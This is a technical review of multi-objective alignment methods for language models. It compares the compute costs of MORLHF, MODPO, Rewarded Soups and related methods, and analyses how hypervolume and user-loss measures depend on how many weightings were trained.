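Zhou and colleagues reported the GPU hours for training one language model, so the ratio between MORLHF and MODPO does not depend on the number of weightings. With LoRA on 80 GB A100 GPUs, MORLHF took 13.8 GPU hours per model for safety alignment and MODPO took 4.0. For long-form question answering, MORLHF took 34.0 and MODPO took 9.4. Training a model for each of the six weightings in the safety experiment would therefore take about 83 GPU hours with MORLHF and 24 with MODPO.

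The per-model figures leave out reward modelling because a developer can train the reward models once and reuse them for every weighting. This is reasonable when training a whole Pareto front of models. In the safety task, MODPO's reward model is a language model trained for harmlessness, and it also serves as the final model when all the weight is on harmlessness.

A developer who wants only one compromise can't spread the training of the harmlessness model over several runs. If that model also takes about 4 GPU hours, MODPO needs about 8 in total, and MORLHF's 13.8 is 1.7 times as much instead of 3.5. The true ratio is somewhat higher because MORLHF must also train its own reward models.

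### MetaAligner's broader accounting

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted more of the process in *MetaAligner*. Their method trains a separate model to rewrite another model's answers to improve them on the objectives named in the prompt. They reported 1,892.3 GPU hours for MORLHF, 405.9 for MODPO and between 120.48 and 403.44 for MetaAligner, depending on its size.

The MORLHF figure of 1,892.3 GPU hours covers two datasets, one with three objectives and one with four. It includes seven reward models, supervised fine-tuning of the starting models, and reinforcement learning on each dataset. The weights were always equal, so this compute produced only one compromise between the objectives per dataset. In the Rewards-in-Context experiment, fewer total GPU hours produced five.

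Yang, Liu and colleagues claim their largest saving in GPU hours, 93.63%, for the smallest MetaAligner, which has 1.1 billion parameters, compared with MORLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model. The saving is 87% for the 7-billion version and 79% for the 13-billion one. MetaAligner also has to generate a second answer to every query. The researchers acknowledge this extra computation but do not include it in the GPU hours.

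The table in the MetaAligner paper doesn't account for MetaAligner's reusability. The paper's experiments apply the same trained rewriters to ten language models, including two available only through a company's interface. MORLHF would need new training runs for each open model. Best-of-n is as reusable as MetaAligner, because a developer can use the same reward models with a new language model without retraining anything.

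### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Later papers mostly agree that MORLHF takes a lot of compute, but they differ widely on how much more it takes than other methods. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported 2,272.84 GPU hours for MORLHF at five weightings, 923.68 for Rewarded Soups and 55.87 for their own method at 11 weightings. MORLHF at 11 weightings would take roughly 5,000 GPU hours, so the comparison understates how much compute their method saves.

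Like MORLHF, ParetoHqD trains a separate model for every weighting. It uses far less compute because it fine-tunes each model on a small set of high-scoring responses that match the weighting. Each weighting needs two rounds of fine-tuning at about 0.56 GPU hours per round, compared with some 450 GPU hours for another MORLHF run. The number of models a method trains, which comparison tables often report, can therefore be a poor guide to how much compute it needs.

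*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares training times on A100 GPUs. MORLHF and Rewarded Soups took the longest, followed by Rewards-in-Context and then the paper's own method, which trains one model to respond to a symbol that stands for the user's trade-offs.

*MOSLIM* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with under 200 GPU hours for MORLHF and 400 for Rewarded Soups. These numbers would make sense if the MORLHF figure covers one weighting and the Rewarded Soups figure covers one run for each of two objectives. A reader who took them as the compute needed for a whole Pareto front would conclude that MORLHF needs less than Rewarded Soups.

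MODPO is not consistently faster than RLHF either. Zhou and colleagues found it more than three times as fast, but *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 5.7 hours for MODPO and 5.1 for RLHF, with three workers each, and 3.4 hours for Rewards-in-Context with two workers. Each worker used only 7 to 11 GB of memory, so these hours are not comparable with hours on a whole A100.

### What the cost tables leave out

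One MORLHF run in these papers took between 13.8 and about 450 GPU hours. Differences in hardware and data explain some of this range. Zhou and colleagues used newer GPUs than Yang and colleagues and, for the safety task, a much smaller dataset. The number of passes over the data also matters, and *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) sets MORLHF to one epoch on an assistant task, three on summarisation and five on a third task. The ratio of two methods' GPU hours is therefore more informative when both figures come from the same paper.

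Tuning is easy to overlook when counting training runs. Trying three values of β at each of five weightings takes 15 runs, or 45 with three random seeds each. A table that counts only the final five runs understates MORLHF's training compute by a factor of nine. New methods need tuning too, and their developers have usually done a lot of it before they measure the compute used.

Storage depends on the training method. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so 11 complete models need 154 GB and 1,001 need 14 TB. With LoRA, the developer can store the frozen model once and keep only the added parameters for each weighting. At the rank of 64 that Yang and colleagues used, each set of added parameters takes about 67 MB if it is attached to two attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so all 1,001 sets would take about 67 GB.

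Someone still has to test and update each of those models and send each user's queries to the right one. Rame and colleagues argue that MORLHF does not scale because of the memory and engineering work it requires, as well as the compute. A merged model from Rewarded Soups takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but Lee and colleagues point out that multi-objective decoding has to run all the single-objective models to produce each token. With five objectives, each answer takes about five times as much compute.

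### What best-of-n costs per query

Best-of-n requires no training, but for every query it generates n responses and scores each one on N objectives. The compute needed for scoring depends on the size of the reward models. Yang and colleagues used two reward models the size of GPT-2-large, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, which add about a fifth to the arithmetic of generating with a 7-billion-parameter model. Two 7-billion-parameter reward models would roughly triple it. Scoring adds proportionally less time than arithmetic, because a reward model can process a whole response at once while a language model has to write it token by token.

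Best-of-n sampling may also make users wait longer, even if the server generates the n responses in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues give three reasons. Some responses may have to queue if the server is full. The batch finishes only when its longest response does, and a larger batch is likely to contain a longer one. The additional responses can slow the generation of every token. A trained model avoids these delays because it generates one response.

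### When training pays for itself

Training is worth its cost once it has saved enough sampling. A trained model saves n − 1 responses per query, so if a GPU generates R responses an hour, the two baselines cost the same after

Q = W · T · R / (n − 1)

queries in total. For a worked example, assume that R is 36,000, or ten responses per second. This is an illustrative figure, and the real one depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the responses. One of Zhou and colleagues' 13.8-hour safety runs then costs as much as 496,800 responses. Best-of-64 needs 63 extra responses per query, so the run pays for itself after about 7,900 queries.

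The same assumptions give these break-even points, before scoring costs:

| n | 1 weighting | 11 weightings | 66 weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 166,000 queries | 1.8 million | 10.9 million |
| 16 | 33,000 | 364,000 | 2.2 million |
| 64 | 7,900 | 87,000 | 520,000 |
| 128 | 3,900 | 43,000 | 258,000 |

Counting the compute used for scoring lowers the number of queries at which training breaks even with best-of-n sampling. If scoring a response takes a fifth as much compute as generating it, the break-even point for one weighting at n = 64 falls from 7,900 queries to about 6,600. Slower generation also lowers it, from 7,900 to about 790 at one response per second instead of ten. A training run that uses more compute raises it. At the original generation speed, a run of 285 GPU hours would need about 163,000 queries to break even, if training and sampling used the same kind of GPU.

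The calculation compares only compute and assumes that the developer would be equally happy with either model's answers. It also treats n as fixed, but a developer who matches KL divergence has to raise n steeply to keep up with a model trained far from its reference. Replacing the underlying language model resets the count because MORLHF then needs new training runs.

For a popular product with one or two settings, 7,900 queries is very few, and training clearly takes less compute. Sampling takes less when there are many weightings and few queries for each, as is usual for a researcher running a comparison. Yang and colleagues evaluated on 2,000 prompts. Drawing 64 responses to each would take 3.6 GPU hours at the assumed speed, and the researcher could reuse those responses for every weighting. Five of the 13.8-hour MORLHF runs, one for each weighting, would take 69 GPU hours. A product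 cannot reuse responses this way because each query normally arrives with only one weighting.

A developer can also train for the popular weightings and sample for the rest. Suppose one weighting gets 100,000 queries a month and ten others get 500 each. At n = 64, sampling for all 11 weightings would take about 184 GPU hours in the first month, and training all 11 models would take 152. Training only the popular one and sampling for the other ten would take about 23. Each of the less popular weightings would need nearly 16 months to reach the 7,900 queries at which training starts to take less GPU time than sampling, and by then the developer may well have moved to a new language model.

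## What a front drawn from a few weightings can and cannot show

Five MORLHF runs usually give five points on a plot of average rewards. A method that accepts any weighting after training can give as many points as its developers choose to measure. So can best-of-n, because the same pool of scored responses can be reused for every weighting. When researchers summarise each front as a single number, part of any difference between the fronts may come only from how many points they measured.

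### Measuring a front by its hypervolume

The usual summary is the hypervolume. Researchers pick a poor reference point r and measure how much of reward space lies between r and a set S of models:

H(S) = volume of { q : r ≤ q ≤ p for some p in S }

The inequalities must hold on every objective. With two objectives, each model defines a rectangle with r at its lower-left corner and the model's average rewards at its upper-right corner. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

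Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, explain that the measure is popular because set A always has a larger hypervolume than set B if every model in B has a counterpart in A that is at least as good on every objective, and the reverse is not true. But a set with the larger hypervolume can still be worse at one end of the front.

Some papers define the measure so that smaller is better. Rame and colleagues, for example, use the area between the front and an ideal point. On a news summarisation task, they report 0.340 for MORLHF and 0.367 for Rewarded Soups, so MORLHF does slightly better.

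### A quarter circle as the true front

Suppose the true front is a quarter circle of radius 1 from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the reference point is the origin. A perfectly trained MORLHF model with weighting w has its scores at the point where the circle meets the ray from the origin in the direction of w. With equal weights, the model scores (0.707, 0.707), and its hypervolume is 0.707² = 0.50.

Now train five models with first weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The three in the middle land at (0.394, 0.919), (0.707, 0.707) and (0.919, 0.394). Cutting the covered area into vertical strips gives

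0.394 × 0.919 + 0.313 × 0.707 + 0.212 × 0.394 = 0.667

Eleven models with weights spaced 0.1 apart cover an area of 0.737, and the whole curve covers π/4, or 0.785. The five-run baseline therefore misses 15% of the full area, even though all its models are optimal.

A rival method measured at eleven weightings gains hypervolume from its finer grid. If it reaches the same fraction of the true front in every direction, its hypervolume is 0.737 times the square of that fraction, which matches the five-run MORLHF baseline when the fraction is 0.951. A method about 5% worse than MORLHF at every weighting would therefore look equally good, and one 3% worse would look better, with a hypervolume of 0.694 against 0.667.

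### How the reference point and the scale affect the result

The origin is a convenient reference point, but the two end models add nothing to a hypervolume measured from it. Each scores 0 on one objective, so its rectangle has no area. Deleting both leaves the hypervolume at 0.667, although a user who cares about only one objective would then lose 8%. With a reference point of (−0.1, −0.1), deleting them lowers the hypervolume from 0.877 to 0.861.

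Moving the reference point can also change which method wins. The rival that is 3% worse everywhere beats the five-run baseline when the reference point is the origin, but loses by 3.634 to 3.667 when it is (−1, −1). A more distant reference point increases the weight of the ends of the front, where both methods have a model and the baseline's is better. Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, give a similar example in which one set leads by 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails by 48 to 49 with another.

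Researchers often compute the reference point from the scores being compared. Lee and colleagues take the worst score on each objective from any method at any weighting and subtract a tenth of the range. This puts the reference point for the baseline and the rival at (−0.1, −0.1), and the rival wins. Adding a third method that scored −1 on both objectives would move it to (−1.2, −1.2), and the rival would lose, though neither of the first two methods had changed. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a similar rule but considers only undominated solutions, so a third method that bad would not move the reference point.

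The scale of the rewards is less of a problem. Multiplying a reward and the reference point's value on that reward by the same positive constant multiplies every hypervolume by that constant, so the ranking does not change. But hypervolumes from papers with different reward models or reference points are not comparable, and percentage gains mean little by themselves because they depend on the reference point. The hypervolume of eleven perfect runs is 10.5% larger than that of five when the reference point is the origin, but only 1.9% larger when it is (−1, −1).

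### What a user loses between two weightings

Hypervolume does not measure the reward each user gets, so a 15% shortfall in area can correspond to a much smaller loss for a particular user. For a user with weights (0.85, 0.15), who falls between two of the five trained models, the best point on the circle has a weighted reward of 0.863. The model at (1, 0) gives 0.85, which is about 1.5% less.

The loss is small because, near the best point, the front is nearly parallel to the user's line of equal weighted reward. A short move along the front therefore loses about as much weighted reward on one objective as it gains on the other. On the circle, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the spacing between models cuts the largest loss to about a quarter. In the five-run baseline, the worst-served user has weights of about (0.83, 0.17) and loses 2.0%. With eleven runs,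 the largest loss is 0.5%.

*How good is the Chord algorithm?* (2013) studies how to cover a front to a given accuracy with as few weighted-sum optimisations as possible. On the quarter circle, keeping every user's loss below 2% takes four well-placed runs, below 1% takes six, and below 0.1% takes 18.

Hayes and colleagues recommend measures based on users' losses. Maximal utility loss is the largest shortfall any user suffers. Expected utility is the average utility across an assumed distribution of users when each chooses the best model in the set for them. If the first weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the five-run baseline has an expected utility of 0.806 and the whole circle has 0.812, a difference of 0.6%. By this measure, a rival tested at eleven weightings would have to be within about 0.5% of the true front to tie with the baseline, whereas within 5% was enough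 under hypervolume.

Expected utility needs no reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it does need a sensible guess about who the users are. The choice of measure also matters in practice. When Hayes and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated dam, one training iteration nearly doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%.

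### Filling the gaps by choosing at random

A developer with five models can also offer compromises between them without more training, by choosing between two neighbouring models at random for each prompt, with fixed probabilities. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this a mixture policy. Its average rewards lie on the straight line between those of the two models. Each prompt still needs only one response, but both models have to be available.

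Mixing fills in the chords between the five points on the circle and raises the hypervolume from 0.667 to 0.765, which is higher than eleven models reach without mixing. According to the survey, only adjacent models should be mixed. An even mixture of the two end models averages (0.5, 0.5), far below the equal-weight model at (0.707, 0.707).

A mixture of two models has a KL divergence from the reference model that is at most the weighted average of the two models' divergences, so mixing does not gain reward by moving further from the reference model.

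The table compares perfect MORLHF runs with a rival that is 3% worse in every direction. "Linear users" are people whose satisfaction is a weighted sum of the average rewards. Losses are relative to the true front.

| Measure | One run | Five runs | Eleven runs | Rival at eleven weightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from the origin | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0.694 |
| The same, with mixing | 0.500 | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.736 |
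| Expected utility for linear users | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.786 |
| Largest loss to a linear user | 29% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The rival method beats the five-run baseline only in the first row. If both methods use mixing, the rival has to be within about 1% of the true front to match the baseline's hypervolume.

However, mixing two models doesn't help users whose utility is a weighted sum of the rewards. A mixture's weighted reward is an average of the two models' weighted rewards, so it never exceeds the better one. The extra area therefore has no value to these users, which is part of why Hayes and colleagues object to hypervolume.

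Random choice is also unsuitable for some applications. The survey gives the example of choosing between two medical treatments by coin toss, which may be unethical. Mixing suits people who care about average behaviour over many prompts. It doesn't help a user who wants every answer to be balanced, because the system could be very helpful on half the prompts and very cautious on the rest.

### Other measures that depend on the grid

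Some measures are even more sensitive than hypervolume to the number of points. Hayes and colleagues describe a sparsity score, which adds up the squared gaps between neighbouring values on each objective and divides by the number of gaps. A lower score is better. On the quarter circle, the score is 0.152 for five perfect models and 0.026 for eleven, so it mainly reflects how many models someone trained.

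Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest point of the method being scored. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) builds the reference front by merging the undominated points of seven methods. Merging the five-run baseline with the rival from the table gives a front with five baseline points and six rival points. The baseline's average distance is 0.083 and the rival's is 0.014. The rival scores about six times better despite being worse at every weighting, because its points fill the gaps between the baseline's points and become part of the reference front.

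The bias can also favour the sparse baseline. *UniARM* (2026) and Lee and colleagues report an inner product, the average weighted reward over the weightings tested. If researchers averaged each method over its own grid, five perfect models would score 0.846 and eleven would score 0.830. The smaller grid would score higher because the best possible weighted reward on the circle is 1 at the ends and 0.707 in the middle, and the ends make up two fifths of the smaller grid but two elevenths of the larger one. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same grid for every method.

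They also report the preference gap, the difference between the weighted rewards of the best-served and worst-served weightings, and warn that it can be small for a model that ignores the weighting. On the quarter circle, the single equal-weight model has a weighted reward of 0.707 for every weighting, so its gap is zero. A perfect range of models leaves most users far better off, but neither the gap nor the minimum reflects this, because the gap rises to 0.293 and the minimum stays at 0.707.

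### Claims that a sparse grid undermines and claims that survive

A sparse baseline is poor evidence for any claim about the front as a whole. If a new method has a larger hypervolume, covers more of the front or leaves smaller gaps, the reason may be that its developers measured more points. A sparse baseline also doesn't show that MORLHF prevents smooth control, because a user with only five models has to jump from one compromise to the next however the models were trained.

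*GraphAllocBench* points out that a large hypervolume does not show whether a model reliably gives the right compromise for a single request. A model that always swapped the two weights would produce the same set of points, and so the same hypervolume, but would give the wrong compromise for nearly every request.

Dominance at equal KL divergence is much harder to attribute to training too few weightings. Suppose the equal-weight MORLHF model averages (0.60, 0.60) and a new method reaches (0.65, 0.65) with the same divergence from the reference model. The MORLHF run must have fallen short of its exact solution, unless the test differed from the training objective. Training more weightings might produce other good models, but it would not improve this one.

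The same reasoning applies when neither model dominates the other. If a trained MORLHF model p is optimal for its weighting w, every model q with no higher KL divergence must satisfy

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ ≤ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Researchers can check this for every rival model at every trained weighting, using average rewards they already have. With the five-run baseline, a rival model at (0.97, 0.22) lies beyond the chord between the baseline's last two points. The gap in the grid could explain this, because at each of the five weightings the rival's weighted reward is no higher than that of the baseline model trained there. A gap cannot explain a rival model at (0.95, 0.40), whose weighted reward at weights (0.7, 0.3) is 0.785, compared with 0.762 for the baseline model trained at those weights.

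If all five runs are optimal and have the same KL divergence, the chords and the inequalities together bound the true front's hypervolume between 0.765 and 0.796. Five such runs can therefore give a close estimate of the whole front, even though their own hypervolume is only 0.667.

If a baseline trained at only a few weightings still beats a rival measured at more, that is strong evidence for the baseline. Adding a model never lowers a set's hypervolume from a fixed reference point, so further baseline runs could not shrink its lead. On the quarter circle, five perfect runs beat a rival measured at eleven weightings only if the rival is more than 4.9% worse. Yang and colleagues found MORLHF consistently ahead of Rewarded Soups on their assistant task, using five weightings for MORLHF and steps of 0.1 for Rewarded Soups. MORLHF's smaller number of weightings makes that result more convincing,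 though a difference in KL divergence could still have contributed.

Measurement noise also tends to favour the method with more points, because each point is another chance for an overestimate to extend the front. If a reward has a standard deviation of 1 across responses, its average over 2,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.022, which is larger than the 0.013 lost by the user with weights (0.85, 0.15). Hayes and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the chosen models separately and thoroughly before relying on their scores.

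### Where the gaps matter more

The quarter circle is easy to trace with a few weightings because it bends at the same rate everywhere. Suppose the front instead consists of straight lines joining (0, 1), (0.35, 0.98), (0.8, 0.8), (0.98, 0.35) and (1, 0). The corner at (0.98, 0.35) is best for first weights between 0.71 and 0.95, so a grid that jumps from 0.7 to 1 misses it. The grid also misses the opposite corner at (0.35, 0.98), and its runs at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 all land on (0.8, 0.8).

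The five-run baseline now has only three distinct models and a hypervolume of 0.64, against 0.766 for eleven runs. An eleven-run rival that was nearly 9% worse everywhere would therefore tie with it. The user with weights (0.85, 0.15) loses 4.0%, compared with 1.5% on the circle. Mixing raises the baseline's hypervolume to 0.80, which is still below the whole front's 0.854.

Badly scaled rewards can do more damage than a sharp bend in the front. If the second reward's scale is eight times the first's, the three middle runs all reach at least 96% of the maximum on the second objective but at most 28% on the first. When the axes are rescaled to make the front a quarter circle again, the five runs have a hypervolume of 0.273 and eleven runs have 0.624. Rescaling the results after training cannot recover the missing compromises. Even with well-scaled rewards, Lee and colleagues found that the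 weightings that need the most training differ between pairs of objectives, so a grid that works for one pair may work poorly for another.

A third objective makes the front much harder to cover with a few runs. If the front is one eighth of a sphere of radius 1, a single equal-weight run has a hypervolume of 0.192 out of a possible 0.524, or 37%, compared with 64% on the quarter circle. A user who cares about only one objective gets a score 42% below the best available. A grid in steps of one third has ten weightings, but nine of them put no weight on at least one objective. On this front, the nine resulting models score 0 on any objective with no weight and add no hypervolume measured from the origin, so all ten runs together have the same hypervolume as the equal-weight run alone.

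Users with thresholds can also lose much more than users with linear preferences. Suppose someone wants an average harmlessness of at least 0.5 and as much helpfulness as possible. The highest helpfulness on the quarter circle that meets this threshold is 0.866, but the most helpful model that meets it, out of the five, has 0.707, a loss of 18%. With eleven models the loss is 4%.

Mixing does help this user. Choosing between two neighbouring models so that harmlessness averages exactly 0.5 gives a helpfulness of 0.847 and cuts the loss to 2%. But if every response has to meet the threshold, not just the average, the developer has to train or select for that rule directly.

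## How published comparisons ran these baselines and what they found

Researchers comparing MORLHF with newer methods have usually trained it at six weightings or fewer. The table gives the number of weightings in each comparison.

| Comparison | MORLHF | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues, summarisation | a range | any weighting |
| Rame and colleagues, other text tasks with two rewards | 1 | any weighting |
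| Zhou and colleagues, safety | 6 | 6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, question answering | 4 | 4 |
| Yang and colleagues, two rewards | 5 | 11 |
| Yang and colleagues, three rewards | 1 | 13 |
| Shi and colleagues, summarisation | 11 | 11 |
| Shi and colleagues, three rewards | none | 13 |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Gu and colleagues | 5 | 11 |
| Lu, Wang and colleagues | 3 | weights change during training |

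Yang and colleagues write that they used 10 weightings for Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context, but their list runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 11. The 11 MORLHF weightings listed for Shi and colleagues come from their description of a plot that shows all three methods. Their appendix on training does not list the MORLHF weightings separately, so they may have trained MORLHF with fewer.

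The last two comparisons are from 2025, and *MATO* still used a coarse grid in 2026, so the practice has not changed much. However, Lee and colleagues gave every method the same grid.

### Training on the sum or averaging the parameters

Rewarded Soups is the easiest method to compare with MORLHF because the two share most of their training setup. Rame and colleagues started every text run from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, trained it using PPO and LoRA with default settings, and changed only the reward between runs. A MORLHF run with all its weight on one reward is therefore the same as the run that produces one of the models Rewarded Soups averages. Apart from random variation, the two methods' fronts have the same endpoints and can differ only between them.

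One published comparison trained MORLHF over a range of weightings on two summarisation tasks, with one reward model for completeness and one for factuality. By its measure of hypervolume, where smaller is better, MORLHF scored 0.340 on Reuters news and Rewarded Soups scored 0.367, or 8% worse. On Reddit posts, Rewarded Soups did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186 for MORLHF, a gap of less than 1%.

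Rame and colleagues conclude that averaging matches the method that takes more compute. The Reddit result is consistent with that, though such a small gap could easily come from chance or from the larger number of points that averaging can supply. The number of points cannot explain the Reuters result, because more points would have helped averaging, which lost there.

On the other text tasks with two rewards (answering Stack Exchange questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant), Rewarded Soups trained MORLHF only at the equal weighting. The paper reports sometimes doing this "for computational reasons". The front from weight averaging passed through the MORLHF point, which the paper takes as support for its hypothesis that averaging recovers the whole Pareto front. A single point could have refuted the hypothesis, but it gives little evidence about the rest of the front.

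The rewards also made this an easy test. Outside summarisation, all the reward models rated whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in their architecture and training. Two such models probably rate most answers similarly. Rame and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that averaging comes close to the Pareto front if the trained parameters stay close together. Similar ratings should make the parameters more likely to stay close.

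Rewarded Soups, which averages model weights, did worse when the objectives conflicted more. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on Anthropic's assistant data, pairing helpfulness with either harmlessness or humour. MORLHF consistently outperformed Rewarded Soups, and the set-up is unlikely to explain the gap because both methods used the same fine-tuned starting model, PPO settings and reward models.

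Yang and colleagues suggest that interpolating the parameters lowers performance. Part of the gap may also come from differences in KL divergence from the reference model. Averaging keeps only a fraction of the change from each training run, so an averaged model may stay closer to the reference model than a MORLHF model trained at the same weighting.

Other comparisons found similar results. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of Rewarded Soups that averages models trained with direct preference optimisation, and MODPO consistently beat it on the safety task. Shi and colleagues found that multi-objective decoding clearly outperformed Rewarded Soups on every pair of assistant rewards. Averaging therefore seems a reasonable substitute for MORLHF when the rewards mostly agree, but a worse one when they conflict.

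### When the methods start from different models

Yang and colleagues also report that Rewards-in-Context reached a better front than MORLHF, with an especially large lead in summarising Reddit posts in one sentence. The rewards for that task were a measure of faithfulness to the post and one of two models of human preference.

Yang and colleagues explain Rewards-in-Context's large lead over MORLHF by the different models the two methods started from. The original Llama-2 model scored well on faithfulness but poorly on human preference. Fine-tuning it on the summaries people preferred raised its preference scores but lowered its faithfulness, which they attribute to forgetting. MORLHF started from this fine-tuned model and struggled to improve faithfulness. Rewards-in-Context started from the original model and learned from both good and bad summaries, each labelled with its scores.

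If this explanation is right, MORLHF lost partly because it began with a fine-tuning step that Rewards-in-Context skipped. The KL penalty would have made the problem worse by pulling every MORLHF model back towards the fine-tuned model, which was less faithful. Starting MORLHF from the original Llama-2 model would test the explanation. The current result supports Rewards-in-Context as a complete method, but it is weak evidence against training on a weighted sum.

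KL divergence is another possible explanation, and it also applies to the assistant task. The MORLHF runs used a KL coefficient of 0.2 and a target KL divergence of 3, while Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes without a KL penalty. Rewards-in-Context may therefore have gained some of its reward by moving further from the fine-tuned model.

The coarse MORLHF grid is a less likely explanation because Yang and colleagues compared curves on a plot and did not calculate hypervolumes. If the Rewards-in-Context curve passes outside the five MORLHF points, training MORLHF at six more weightings would not move those points.

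The weightings printed beside the points also need careful reading, because the two methods use them differently. MORLHF maximises the weighted sum directly. With two objectives, Rewards-in-Context requests the highest score on any objective with a weight of at least 0.5. For a smaller weight, it lowers the requested score in proportion.

The scores are standardised, and the highest and lowest requests are about four standard deviations from the mean. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore become requests for scores of about 4 and 0.8, and equal weights become a request for 4 on both. The resulting model may not have the best weighted reward for the user who chose those weights, and entering different weights might give a better result. Comparing whole fronts is therefore fairer than comparing points with the same weights.

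Yang and colleagues tried a simpler rule, making each request proportional to its weight, and got a worse Pareto front. They therefore adjusted how their own method interprets the weights, but list only one set of PPO settings for MORLHF.

The conclusion that Rewards-in-Context gave the most balanced results rests on a single equal-weight comparison with three rewards. However, MORLHF is trained to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards, not to balance them. A model scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has a higher equal-weight reward than one scoring 0.5 on everything, so the MORLHF model may have been less balanced but still done better on the objective it was trained for.

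### Matched weightings and measured KL divergence

Zhou and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison. They used the same reference model, weightings and values of β for MODPO and MORLHF, so neither a sparse grid nor a different starting model can explain the results.

In the safety experiment with simulated feedback, the MODPO front at β = 0.1 was at least as good as the MORLHF front, and the two methods gained about the same reward at a given KL divergence. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, and MORLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. MODPO's lead was clearer at β = 0.5, but its KL divergence was also higher.

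Zhou and colleagues suggest that MORLHF did well on harmlessness because a model can become harmless by refusing to answer. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model already produces, and a refusal is easier to sample than a good answer to a difficult prompt. If they are right, limited exploration held back the MORLHF runs, and more samples per prompt or longer training might have improved their helpfulness.

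They then trained both methods on real human comparisons and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge the answers against those of the reference model. MODPO again had the better front at β = 0.1. Neither method had trained on the judges' scores, so exploiting a reward model's errors would not have helped.

The question-answering experiments in the MODPO paper paired overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness, using weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 on overall preference. The MODPO loss divides by this weight, so it cannot be zero, which probably explains why the grid starts at 0.1. The fronts therefore leave out users who care only about factuality, for example, although MORLHF could have served them.

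MODPO was ahead on all three pairs at a similar KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues attribute noise to the discrete rewards, but that noise can only partly explain MODPO's lead, since a smaller lead remained for completeness, which has a continuous score.

MORLHF had trained on the reward models that graded the answers, while MODPO had learned overall preference directly from the human comparisons, so the evaluation should, if anything, have favoured MORLHF. MORLHF still lost, which suggests that its training fell well short of the best achievable result.

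In experiments by Yang and colleagues, MODPO balanced harmlessness and helpfulness effectively on the assistant task but failed to balance the two rewards on Reddit summaries. Rewards-in-Context beat it on both tasks. A ranking from one pair of tasks may therefore not hold for another task or another team's implementation.

### Combining models while they write

Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding with MORLHF on the same kinds of task that Yang and colleagues used, also with Llama-2 7B. On Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, the Pareto front for multi-objective decoding was generally above those of MORLHF and Rewarded Soups. On the assistant task, multi-objective decoding did worse than MORLHF when the objectives were harmlessness and humour.

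All three methods started from the same fine-tuned model, so forgetting before reinforcement learning cannot explain why MORLHF did worse on summaries. If the stated grid of 11 weightings is right, testing MORLHF at too few weightings cannot explain it either.

A perfect MORLHF run would reach the exact solution to the penalised objective, which decoding could at best match. Decoding's lead over MORLHF must therefore come from imperfect training, from a difference in KL divergence, or from picking the most likely token at each step instead of sampling.

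Imperfect training is plausible because each PPO run lasted only 100 batches. Decoding with two objectives also uses models from two such runs for every answer, while a MORLHF model comes from only one. The result shows that combining two briefly trained models can beat briefly training one model on the sum of the rewards, but not what would happen with longer runs.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone are not a complete argument for a method. They say they could not measure KL divergence directly because decoding does not produce a model to sample from, so they printed example responses to show that the method had not strayed far from the reference model. However, if a method always gives the same response y to a prompt, the KL divergence on that prompt is just

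−log π_ref(y|x)

The researchers could have calculated this by scoring each decoded response with the reference model.

Harmlessness and humour may have suited MORLHF because training for one seems to help with the other. The model trained only for humour averaged 0.45 on harmlessness, and the one trained only for harmlessness averaged 0.61 on humour. The model trained for helpfulness scored below zero on both. When two rewards are high for many of the same responses, their sum gives the model a strong and consistent training signal.

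With all three assistant rewards, Shi and colleagues compared their decoding method only with Rewarded Soups, and they report that decoding had a 12.8% higher weighted reward at equal weights. Their table also lists the scores of the three single-objective models. The last column below, calculated from those scores, gives the weighted reward of the best single-objective model at each weighting.

| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | Decoding | Rewarded Soups | Best single-objective model |
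|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |

Shi and colleagues tested ten weightings that put some weight on every objective. Decoding beat Rewarded Soups at seven of them, but at all ten, one of the single-objective models had a higher weighted reward than either method. With equal weights, for example, the model trained only for humour beat both.

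Combining the models may still be useful to someone who wants to avoid a low score on any objective. The equal-weight decoding result averaged 0.15 on helpfulness, 0.50 on harmlessness and 0.67 on humour, while the humour model averaged −0.11, 0.45 and 1.64. The humour model may also have moved further from the reference model, since the KL penalty usually restrains training on a single reward less than training on an average.

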